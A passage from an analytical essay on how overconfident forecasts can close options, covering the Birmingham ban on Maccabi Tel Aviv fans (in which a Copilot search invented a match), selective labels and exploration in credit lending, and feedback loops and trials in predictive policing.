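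This is a serious gap in the evidence for the causal claim. An experiment based on the clinic example could help fill it. Officials would choose between closing the clinic, keeping it open for good, and paying 2 to decide in a year. The true chance of low demand would be 80%, but half of the officials would be shown 98%. If the officials shown 98% were more likely to close the clinic at once, and the others were more likely to pay to wait, the exaggerated forecast would have led officials to close an option too early.

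The experiment should also include cases where the true chance is 98% and closing at once is the better choice. Otherwise a display that made people put off every decision would look like a success.

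## From one official's deference to an institution's commitment

If one manager trusts an overconfident forecast and decides to close a clinic, someone more senior can still stop the closure. The option of keeping the clinic open is lost when the rest of the institution also acts on the forecast or no longer has the means to do anything else. That can happen because a recommendation comes without alternatives, officials must justify disagreeing with a model but not agreeing with it, skilled staff leave, managers sign long contracts, or many institutions adopt the same model. The evidence for the first two causes is limited, and the case for the other three rests mainly on argument.

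### Steps towards a commitment

According to the law article on private accountability, algorithms tend to present a single best answer. Suppose the health authority's board receives a paper that compares closing the clinic only with keeping it open for good. Even if the paper gives a calibrated 80% chance of low demand, the board will close the clinic, because the paper leaves out the better option of waiting a year. So a calibrated forecast is not enough to protect the board. The clearest real example, a ban on football fans in Birmingham, involved a recommendation from police officers rather than from a model.

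Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that requiring officials to justify overriding a model, but not following it, makes agreement the easier choice. But the experiment tested individuals, so the effect on an institution has to be inferred. Suppose loan officers see 1,000 forecasts a year and disagree with 100 of them. If the paperwork deters half of those overrides, recorded agreement rises from 90% to 95%, even though the model has not improved. A manager who mistakes agreement for accuracy may conclude that the loan officers add little.

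The manager may then dismiss them and sign a long contract for the model. No study described so far follows an institution through this step, but a hypothetical example shows how it could close an option. Suppose a lender could at first return to human judgement for $1 million. After it dismisses its loan officers and signs the contract, returning would cost another $4 million to hire and train replacements and $5 million to end the contract early. If the lender then finds that the model's errors will cost it $6 million more than the officers' would have, it should keep the model, because leaving now costs $10 million. If it had found this out before the dismissals and the contract, it should have left, because leaving would have cost only $1 million.

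Overconfidence makes this commitment look cheap. A lender that thinks there is only a 1% chance it will ever want to leave will put the expected cost of the extra $9 million at no more than $90,000. If the true chance is 20%, the expected cost could be as much as $1.8 million. But a lender could also sign the contract knowing the true risk, because the model saves enough on wages to justify it.

The last step removes alternatives outside the institution. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates and their errors are independent, all five will reject the same good candidate only once in 100,000 cases. If three of them share a model that makes the same errors for each, the figure is one in 1,000, and if all five share it, one in ten. Li, Li and Cong's finding that language models' forecasting errors were strongly correlated suggests that even different models may offer less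 variety than they seem to. It doesn't show that institutions using those models have closed the same options.

### Other reasons for the same decision

An institution can take any of these steps for reasons unrelated to a forecast. It may act because it had already decided, wants to save money or is under political pressure, and then use the forecast to justify its choice.

To tell these explanations apart, we can ask what the institution would have done with a well-calibrated forecast. A lender determined to cut its wage bill regardless of the consequences would have dismissed its loan officers even if the model's stated error rate had been correct. If a minister has told a health authority to close one clinic, the forecast can affect which clinic closes but not whether one does. In either case, better calibration would not have kept the option open.

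Nobody can observe what the institution would have done without the forecast, but the order of events gives clues. If the institution changed its position after receiving the forecast, the forecast may have influenced the decision. If it had already settled on a position and then looked only for supporting evidence, it probably used the forecast as justification. A forecast can also serve both purposes when it convinces one group of officials, who then use it to convince another.

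### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

In October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended this. The Home Secretary later asked the police inspectorate to examine the evidence. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the chief inspector's preliminary findings on 14 January. A second inquiry, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), followed in February.

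Between them, the two inquiries and a letter from the chief constable, Guildford (2026), give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager searches for Maccabi's last match in Britain with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and gets a match that never happened |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager reports the result to the officers planning the operation |
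| 1 October | The force speaks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | The force briefs the advisory group |
| 10 October | A commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group advises a ban |
| 24 October | The force gives the group a written report that includes the invented match |
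| 6 November | Aston Villa plays Maccabi without visiting fans |

Cooke found that the force had presented its case so strongly that the group had "little or no option" but to accept a ban as the only workable way to protect the public. An unusually large number of senior officers had attended the meetings. Yet police have other ways to manage a risky match, such as keeping visiting fans in a "bubble", away from home fans and local residents. The Home Affairs Committee also criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

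This is good evidence that a recommendation can crowd out alternatives, but it didn't involve an AI forecast. Police officers made the key forecast, that serious disorder was likely if the fans came. The invented match was a false statement about the past that anyone could have exposed by checking a fixture list.

The invented match also did not cause the first decision. The force already had it in September, when officers were still planning for Maccabi's fans to attend, and the advisory group did not receive it until eight days after advising the ban. At most, it could have affected the group's second review on 24 October, which the chair had called "a wholly fresh consideration".

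Other AI output may have contributed earlier. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, though it did not identify which claims. But the force already preferred a ban by 9 October, when the chair wrote to ask for a clearer rationale for that preference. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, but added that the commanders would have had them in mind. So AI may have strengthened the argument for the ban, but there is no sign that it gave the force the idea.

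It is also hard to tell whether the officers' forecast was overconfident, because neither inquiry reports a probability and one match would not have been enough to test it. Because of the ban, nobody will ever know what would have happened if the fans had come. The inspectorate could, however, check the evidence behind the forecast. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. All but the invented match made the fans or the disorder look more dangerous than the evidence supported. For example, the report said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police said that one person had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown in.

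Careless errors would probably have fallen in both directions. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

### Had the force already decided?

Cooke found that the force's early plans showed a genuine wish to accommodate the visiting fans, and that it came to favour a ban after talking to the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. Information about Amsterdam therefore does seem to have influenced the force's decision.

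After that, the force looked mainly for evidence to support a ban. The only foreign police it spoke to were the Dutch, although Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, according to a statement by the Home Secretary carried by Westminster Brief. Before recommending the ban, the force spoke to a Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that a ban would be badly received. It consulted the local Jewish community only after making the recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban.

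Requests for reasons seem to have made this worse. The chair asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October, and the force replied with the inaccurate letter. After public criticism of the ban, the chair asked for a written report, and the force sent a longer document with more false claims. Asking people to defend their own forecast gives them a reason to make it sound more certain. Asking someone else to argue for the alternatives might have worked better, but the advisory group did not try this.

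The evidence about money is indirect. Cooke suggested that a firm promise of special government funding might have stopped the force from dismissing some alternatives. If so, they looked too expensive regardless of the forecast. But neither inquiry found that the force sought the ban to save money, and policing the match without visiting fans still cost about £2 million.

Political pressure is harder to rule out. Two councillors who had campaigned against the match took part in the advisory group's first meeting. The Home Affairs Committee could not determine whether politics had caused the decision. Cooke found no evidence that political interference or antisemitism had influenced individual officers. The force had also dealt with serious disorder by visiting Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. Its wish to avoid a repeat could explain some of its caution, even without any forecast about Maccabi.

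It is also uncertain whether the ban came too early. Aston Villa had asked for the decisive meeting to take place sooner, and the match was still three weeks away. A few more days might have been enough to call police in Athens or Copenhagen and to meet local Jewish representatives. But the club and the police also needed time to prepare, and neither inquiry estimated how much harm a delay would have done.

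Once the ban was public, it became harder to reverse. The Prime Minister said the ban was wrong, and the government offered to help the police find another solution. The publicity drew attention to the match, and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson announced plans to attend a counter-protest. The Home Affairs Committee heard that the government's intervention had increased the risk, and thought that a private offer of resources a week earlier might have changed the outcome.

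### How an AI error loses its label

The invented match spread within the force without anyone recognising it as doubtful AI output. The intelligence manager emailed the search result to the officer in charge of tactics, who put it in the operational plan and later in the report to the advisory group. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. He then wrote to correct this, explaining that on 9 January he had learned of the Copilot search. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it.

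Psychologists usually test automation bias in people who know that the advice comes from a machine. But by the time the advisory group read about the match, the claim appeared to come from the police. An institution can therefore rely on AI output even if only one employee ever consulted the AI. Unlike the lender in the example, which had lost the necessary skills, the force had specialist intelligence staff who could have checked the report, but Cooke found that some of its material had bypassed them.

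The force has since suspended Copilot, according to The Jewish Chronicle. That should keep some false facts out of its reports, but it doesn't address officers who look only for evidence on one side. The inspectorate's final report in September 2026 also dealt with the missing label. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate called for guidance under which members of advisory groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify the output.

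The police watchdog for England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is still deciding whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it was investigating five people. It saw an indication that three may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford (now retired), a senior officer, and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The other two are senior officers being investigated for possible misconduct. The IOPC had announced no findings against any of the five, and stressed that an investigation does not necessarily lead to proceedings.

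### Officials who don't simply defer

Research on officials who use algorithmic tools is more reassuring about individuals. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public officials about how they used such tools. Most often, they combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common, and simple deference was rare. Their choice seemed to depend on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it, whether it matched their expectations, and what they thought of human judgement.

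Interviews record how people describe their own behaviour, and people who defer to a machine may not notice that they do. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment could also have said truthfully that they combined the AI's estimates with their own, but they sometimes abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one.

Snow's findings nevertheless give reason to doubt that overconfident forecasts usually close options because front-line staff obey them blindly. If the forecasts close options at all, they may more often do so through the decisions of managers who buy the tools, set staffing levels and choose which alternatives a board will see. Loan officers may treat a model's forecasts with healthy suspicion and still lose their jobs because a director believed its stated accuracy. The lender would then lose people who can notice the model's mistakes and take over if it fails.

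## Credit: refused applicants and missing evidence

A lender that keeps its loan officers may still lack the evidence to notice that its model is wrong. It sees whether approved borrowers repay but not whether refused applicants would have, a problem known as selective labels.

### How a wrong refusal goes uncorrected

A typical lending model goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. The lender trains the model on past loans.
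2. The model predicts each new applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender refuses applicants below a threshold.
3. The lender records whether the approved applicants repay.
4. It retrains the model on the enlarged data, which contain nothing new about the people it refused.

If the model underestimates a group's risk of default, defaults soon reveal the mistake, but if it overestimates the risk so much that the lender makes no loans to the group, there are no repayments to reveal it.

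Suppose a $1,000 loan earns the lender $150 if the borrower repays and loses $850 otherwise. The lender breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay, because 0.85 × 150 = 0.15 × 850. For one group of applicants, the model predicts 80% repayment, but the true rate is 90%. The lender expects to lose $50 per loan and refuses everyone in the group, although it would have gained an average of $50 per loan. Because it makes no loans to the group, it collects no repayment data that could correct next year's model, and the error persists.

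A trial of 200 loans would probably expose it. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, and the measured rate would fall below 85% in only about 1 trial in 100.

The model in this example is too pessimistic about individual borrowers but not overconfident, because its prediction of 80% is further from certainty than the true rate of 90%. Any overconfidence is in how precisely the lender thinks it knows the group's rate. If the model gives a range of 78% to 82%, a trial looks like a waste of about $10,000. If it gives 65% to 95%, which may be more realistic for a group with few past loans, the lender can see that the group might be profitable.

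Suppose 1,000 people from the group apply every year for five years. If the model is right, the trial loses about $10,000. If the true rate is 90%, the lender can gain $50 on each of 5,000 loans, or $250,000. The trial is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that the true rate is 90% (10,000 / 260,000). A lender that is 99% sure of its model will not run the trial. As with the clinic, the option to learn has value, but here the lender has to run the trial to learn.

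### How whole groups drop out of the data

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, use "censoring" for cases where a system refuses everyone with certain characteristics in every round, so it never gets data on their outcomes. Censoring is not always a mistake, since the people refused might really have defaulted, but the lender can't tell whether they would have.

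They describe four ways in which it can start:

- The original data may leave out people from the group who would have repaid, for example because the lender used to avoid their neighbourhood.
- The records may be less accurate for some groups. Suppose 70 of 100 borrowers repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those 70 as defaulters. Only 42 appear to have repaid, so a lender that requires a 50% chance will refuse similar applicants.
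- The lender may tighten its standards. In one simulation, a single change to the first model was enough to exclude a group in every later round.
- Applicants or the available information about them may change after the lender has trained the model.

Chien and colleagues simulated lenders that received 100 new applicants in each of 12 rounds and retrained after every round. They removed from the original data everyone in one group who had repaid. That group made up 15% of the population. In their first setting, the lender then approved nobody from the group, while a lender that started with representative data approved 58.6%.

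The usual performance checks did not reveal this. The model ranked a random repayer above a random defaulter about 80% of the time among borrowers whose outcomes the lender could see, but only 67% of the time in the whole population. The model built by the lender with representative data scored about 78% on both measures, so the worse model appeared slightly better to the lender using it.

Fairness checks can fail in the same way, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. One common standard requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. If a lender checks this using only approved borrowers, the approval rate is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

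A lender can instead predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort comparisons between groups. Suppose it refuses 60% of one group and 20% of another, and underestimates repayment among the refused by 10 points in both. It will underestimate the first group's overall repayment rate by 6 points and the second's by 2, so its estimate of the gap between them will be off by 4 points.

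### Lending in order to learn

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means approving a few applicants the model would refuse in order to see whether they repay. When Chien and colleagues had the simulated lender approve a random 1% of those it would otherwise have refused, the approval rate in the excluded group rose from zero to 14.6%. The model's ranking of the whole population improved from 67% to 74%.

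Random approval is slow when the group is small. If the group makes up 1% of refusals and the lender approves 1% of refused applicants at random, it will make an average of one loan to the group for every 10,000 refusals. A bank that refuses a million people a year would make about 100 such loans a year, so a trial of 200 would take about two years. A lender with 100 refusals a month would wait an average of about eight years to make its first such loan.

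It can speed this up by favouring applicants with the lowest scores, because they are the least likely to get a loan otherwise. In the simulations, this raised the group's approval rate to 21.3% in one setting but to only 1.2% in two others. This approach also gives more loans to the people the model considers most likely to default. If the model is right about them, they may end up with debts and damaged credit records because the lender wanted data. Random approval also treats identical applicants differently, which may be hard to justify to those who are refused.

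Chien and colleagues also tested recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get approved. In the first setting, recourse raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%, and adding random approvals raised it to 53.0%. But they assumed that every refused applicant would follow the advice and apply again. Recourse works best when the changes make people more able to repay, as paying off other debts might, because a change that improves only the score can get applicants approved without making them better borrowers.

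Valdrighi and colleagues have since built exploration into a lending algorithm that also limits the differences between groups. In tests that combined real and simulated data, it did about as well as an algorithm that had access to every applicant's true outcome. No lender took part in either study, so neither shows how applicants who would normally be refused behave when they get real loans.

### An experiment with refused applicants

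*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how a South African lender reconsidered a random selection of the applicants it had refused in 2004. Its managers suspected that branch staff, who made the original decisions with the help of a conventional credit-scoring model, were too strict.

Loan officers divided rejected applicants into 705 clearly unsuitable cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then chose 325 of the marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. The officers' pay gave them a reason to be cautious, and they lent to only 172 of the 325 (53%). Of these borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 new borrowers whom the lender had approved normally. With only 172 marginal loans, the difference could be due to chance.

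The marginal loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the ordinary ones. The lender charged an annual rate of 200%, so a borrower who took 1,000 rand for four months owed 1,470. Even if those who failed to repay in full had paid nothing, the lender would have broken even, before staff costs, if 68% of borrowers repaid in full. On the same rough calculation, the marginal loans earned about 5% of the amount lent and the ordinary loans about 12%. At a lower interest rate, refusing the marginal applicants could have been right.

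The refusals also affected the applicants. Six to twelve months later, marginal applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They did worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, although that result is less certain. After about a year, they were also 7.6 points more likely to have a credit score. A refusal can therefore leave an applicant with less evidence to show the next lender.

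This is good evidence that some refused loans were worth making. But it doesn't show that the lender should have approved everyone, because officers chose which of the 325 would get loans and presumably favoured the most promising. The lender merged with a larger company before it could apply the results.

### When the lender knows too little

Some applicants have credit records too short or sparse to show whether they are likely to repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem in *How Costly is Noise?*, using the credit records of 50 million Americans. They partly worked around the selective labels problem by checking whether refused mortgage applicants had repaid other debts, such as car loans.

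A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default among minority or low-income mortgage applicants than among others, by the same ranking measure that Chien and colleagues used. Training separate models for each group did little to close the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of variables. The gap came mainly from the data, and differences in the records, such as having few loans or a short history, explained about half of it.

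A noisy score can lead to wrong refusals even if the lender's forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose half of a group have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half 65%. A lender that breaks even at 85% will approve the first half if it can tell the two halves apart. If it can't, it should forecast 80% for everyone, which is calibrated, and will refuse them all. Better records would help these applicants, but lowering the model's confidence would not.

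Using a model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson estimate that the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half if credit scores were equally precise for all groups. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who should have had a loan on the evidence available at the time. These results are simulated, and the rest of the gap has other causes, such as real differences in default risk.

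The gap can also sustain itself, because people who can't borrow don't build up the records that would help them borrow later. Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this "credit score hysteresis".

### Whether loan officers help

Loan officers can learn things that a credit record leaves out, but they can also be biased or careless. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared people with an algorithm in a randomised experiment on 140,000 car loan applications. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky or complex ones. They also did worse where their own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

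This is strong evidence against replacing a good model with unaided loan officers. But the profit figure is an average per loan made, so it excludes the money a lender loses by refusing people who would have repaid.

Two other experiments tested whether people can improve a model's recommendations. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that let business customers pay later and relied on an outside firm's neural network to set credit limits. Half of the companies, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

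Companies with the slider departed from the recommendations more often or by larger amounts. They moved credit from the safest customers towards some with lower scores, without lending more in total. Overall, payment behaviour and later credit scores improved more among their customers than among the other companies' customers. The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where companies competed for a customer, discretion increased credit risk, but also sales. The experiment covered only three months after the slider's release, and Costello sat on the scoring firm's advisory board.

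*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the other experiment, in which people evaluated real loan applications. Only some evaluators could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but helped them choose better when to disagree. Evaluators who saw the reasons wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Decisions improved mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another, while too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu gave no effect sizes in the interview.

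Together, the experiments suggest that lenders should usually follow a good model but let people overrule it when they have specific information it lacks. This seems most useful for applicants with thin records, whom a model is also most likely to exclude by mistake.

### A lender that brought back its loan officers

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, report that loan officers at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 the lender switched to an AI system that decided every application without human involvement. In mid-2023 it brought loan officers back to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

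The company reversed course because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, not because it had found the AI to be overconfident. The AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. If borrowers who default on a one-year loan pay nothing, the lender breaks even at 36% interest when about 74% repay, but at 24% it needs about 81%. A borrower with a 77% chance of repaying would become unprofitable even though the forecast had not changed. The company also faced more competition and wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which personal information presumably mattered more.

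An officer now interviews each applicant online for about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024, and compared the officers' terms with the AI's:

| Average | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

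The officers' average profit was about 9% higher, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. They tended to add more value when they wrote long comments about the borrower, or noted that the family would help repay. They added less, or did harm, when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or asked for documents that the AI had already processed.

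In July 2024 the company began judging officers on their loans' default rates as well as on the number they approved. Personal information became more useful after that, but officers who seemed to distrust the AI did more harm.

The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans in the sample. Very few borrowers failed to repay, so many of these refusals look too cautious. But the officers had picked these applicants, and the company collected debts aggressively, sometimes by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates. With so few losses, lending more was also likely to raise profits, and differences in loan size explained most of the variation in what officers added. The estimate of the AI's profit also assumes, among other things, that the company would have lent the money from refused loans to other borrowers.

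By overruling the AI, the officers also gave the company repayment records for more than 11,000 loans that the AI would have refused. Officers chose which of these applicants to approve, so the sample isn't random, and a model retrained on it might become too optimistic about similar applicants whom officers would have turned down. The company has no evidence about applicants whom both the AI and the officer refused, and cannot easily get any, because Chinese privacy rules prevent it from keeping their records.

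### Did overconfident forecasts close options?

The simulation by Chien and colleagues comes closest to passing the first three parts of the test. For one group, the model's training data included only people who had defaulted, so it assigned too high a probability of default to others in the group. The lender relied on the model and the group never got loans, but the researchers had built the error into the data.

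The evidence from real lenders is weakest on whether the forecasts were overconfident. Karlan and Zinman found that some refusals were unprofitable, but the loan officers did not state a probability that anyone could check. Chen and colleagues report what the AI recommended, but not the probability of repayment it estimated. In both cases, the lender could have had a calibrated forecast but set its approval threshold too high.

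It is easier to establish that the lenders relied on these systems. Only 2% of the South African applicants whose rejections the computer left in place received a loan from the lender during the experiment. The Chinese company's AI made every decision for more than two years.

The same decision can close an option for one party and leave it open for another. The South African lender could have approved the same applicants the following month, but the applicants did not simply find the money elsewhere, and some may have lost jobs that a loan would have helped them keep. The Chinese company could return to human judgement only because other lenders still employed loan officers. In 2023 it hired experienced people from other financial institutions, not the ones who had made its decisions before 2021. If every lender had automated at the same time, the company might have found nobody to hire.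 Jansen and colleagues also warn that complete automation risks losing human expertise.

A lender can often test a refusal cheaply before making it permanent policy. At the median loan size of $127, the South African lender's 172 marginal loans put only about $22,000 at risk. But a policy change two years later is too late for an applicant who needs to repair a car to get to work.

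## Policing: patrols, risk lists and self-confirming records

When a mistaken forecast leads a police force to send extra patrols to a neighbourhood, the officers find some crime there, and the new data seem to show that the forecast was right. A lender that wrongly refuses a group of applicants gets no such data, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

Police forecasts concern either places or people. Place-based systems forecast where and when crimes will happen, usually by marking small boxes on a map, and forces use them to direct patrols. Person-based systems forecast who is likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one, and officers may then visit, warn or stop those people. An unnecessary stop can have more serious consequences than an unnecessary patrol, which wastes an officer's time, because the stop can end in a search or an arrest.

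### How patrols come to confirm a forecast

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains this effect with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in the North neighbourhood, and each black ball for a crime recorded in the South neighbourhood. The force draws a ball at random, sends the next patrol to that ball's neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

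With n red balls and s black ones, the chance that the next patrol adds a ball is:

- n/(n + s) × λN for a red ball
- s/(n + s) × λS for a black ball

Here λN and λS are the chances that a patrol finds a crime in North and in South.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first patrol is equally likely to go to either. If it finds a crime in North, the chance that the next patrol goes there rises to 2/3, and after a second find there it rises to 3/4. The split of patrols eventually settles at a value set by chance. Every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one or the other neighbourhood ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

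Old records have a more lasting effect. Suppose North and South have equal amounts of crime, but the urn starts with 60 recorded crimes in North and 40 in South because police used to patrol North more. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to North and 400 to South. If one patrol in ten finds a crime, the force adds 60 records for North and 40 for South, so North still has 60% of the recorded crime.

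A police force that compared its forecast with these new records would find almost perfect agreement. The feedback loop could also make the force overconfident. The standard error of North's share falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 records to half a point with 10,000, so an analyst would report an increasingly narrow range around the wrong figure.

If crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues show that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in another, the second eventually gets all the patrols, though this can take a long time. Suppose a force divides each year's patrols according to the previous year's records. The ratio of patrols between the neighbourhoods then grows by a tenth each year, and a force that starts with an even split takes about 23 years to reach nine to one. If patrols find crime twice as often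 in one neighbourhood, the force reaches that ratio in less than four years.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the record by giving less weight to crimes found in places that police visit often. After finding a crime, the force draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour. A find in North therefore counts with probability s/(n + s). The chance of a new record becomes n/(n + s) × s/(n + s) × λN for North, and s/(n + s) × n/(n + s) × λS for South. The product of the patrol shares is the same in both expressions, so new records are added in the true ratio of λN to λS. In the example, 40% of North's 60 finds count and 60% of South's 40, which makes 24 each, and the record moves towards an even split.

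The correction makes the force disregard 52 of its 100 finds. It also works only if patrols keep visiting both neighbourhoods, so a force that sends every patrol to the top-ranked one can't use it.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues find that these reports don't remove it. Suppose patrols find crime 20% of the time in North and 10% in South, and residents report 100 crimes a year in North and 50 in South. With 1,000 patrols a year, North ends up with 78% of them, although it has only two thirds of the crime.

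Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, put this loop in the same class as the lender's because in both cases the decision determines which new data reach the model. They add that feedback can also reduce a bias, so a loop does not prove that an error is growing.

How closely the urn resembles a real system depends on the data the system uses. In a simulation, Lum and Isaac fed drug arrests in Oakland, California, into a patrol algorithm, which concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods where police had made arrests before. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), reply that most place-based systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary, so any feedback loop should send more patrols to places where people call the police. That is a good answer for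 burglary but not for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

### Trials of place-based forecasts

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested an algorithm that resembles a model of earthquake aftershocks. The algorithm gives each box on the map a background risk based on the past year, plus a temporary increase after each crime. Mohler and his colleague Brantingham co-founded PredPol, which sold this kind of software.

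In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, the algorithm and a human analyst each chose 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, for every shift. Each day, officers received one of the two sets at random, and they did not know that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

Average levels of patrol in the algorithm's boxes were associated with 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction. For the analysts' boxes, the reduction was 3.5%, which could be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Both figures are based on how crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and officers went there when they had time to spare. They have less spare time on days with many burglaries, which could make patrols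 look more effective than they were.

The evidence on accuracy is stronger. In tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, where no officers received the forecasts, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. Its boxes in Maidstone covered 0.11% of the land and contained 9.8% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. That is still only about one crime for every 40 boxes. An officer who sees a box on a map does not see that rate and may think a crime there is likely.

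Two other American trials were less encouraging. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that monthly forecasts had reduced crime in Shreveport, Louisiana, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The forecasting model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, so some of its data depended on where police had been.

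*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to a control group or one of three responses to the same kind of forecast. Weekly property crime was 3% to 8% lower where a marked car patrolled the forecast areas, although Ratcliffe cautions that the statistics can't establish that the cars caused the difference. Neither sending unmarked cars nor telling officers about the areas at roll call made a clear difference. In the roll-call districts, violent crime rose relative to the controls, according to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*. A forecast can therefore have little effect if the police don't change what they do.

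In 2023, the news organisation The Markup ran the best-known check outside a trial, comparing about 23,600 forecasts from PredPol, by then called Geolitica, with reported crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) recounts that the forecasts almost never matched a crime. This poor result does not establish overconfidence, because each forecast covered a small area, where crime is rare even if the risk is high, and gave no probability to compare with the outcome.

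In the Los Angeles trial, police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but no more per reported crime, and the racial make-up of those arrested did not change significantly. Feeding the extra arrests back into the model could have started the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, but the model used only reported burglaries and thefts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for systems that use arrests or personal information. They also could not tell whether arrests were already biased before the trial.

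### Lists of people

Chicago police launched the Strategic Subject List in 2012. It gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of shooting someone or being shot. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the department. Even if 10,000 of them had shot someone or been shot within a year, they would have made up less than 4% of the group.

The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version of the list and, according to the R Street Institute, found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on the list faced a higher risk of arrest but were no less likely to be shot. These findings reflect how police used the list, so the scores could still have been accurate. But the city's inspector general called the scores unreliable and criticised the programme for attaching consequences to arrests that had never led to a conviction. If a high score brings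 more police attention, and the resulting arrests count towards the next score, the list can confirm itself just as the patrol records do.

From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag likely offenders, including children. Deputies visited them and their families repeatedly, often at night. Former deputies said their leaders wanted them to keep up the pressure until people moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme for good.

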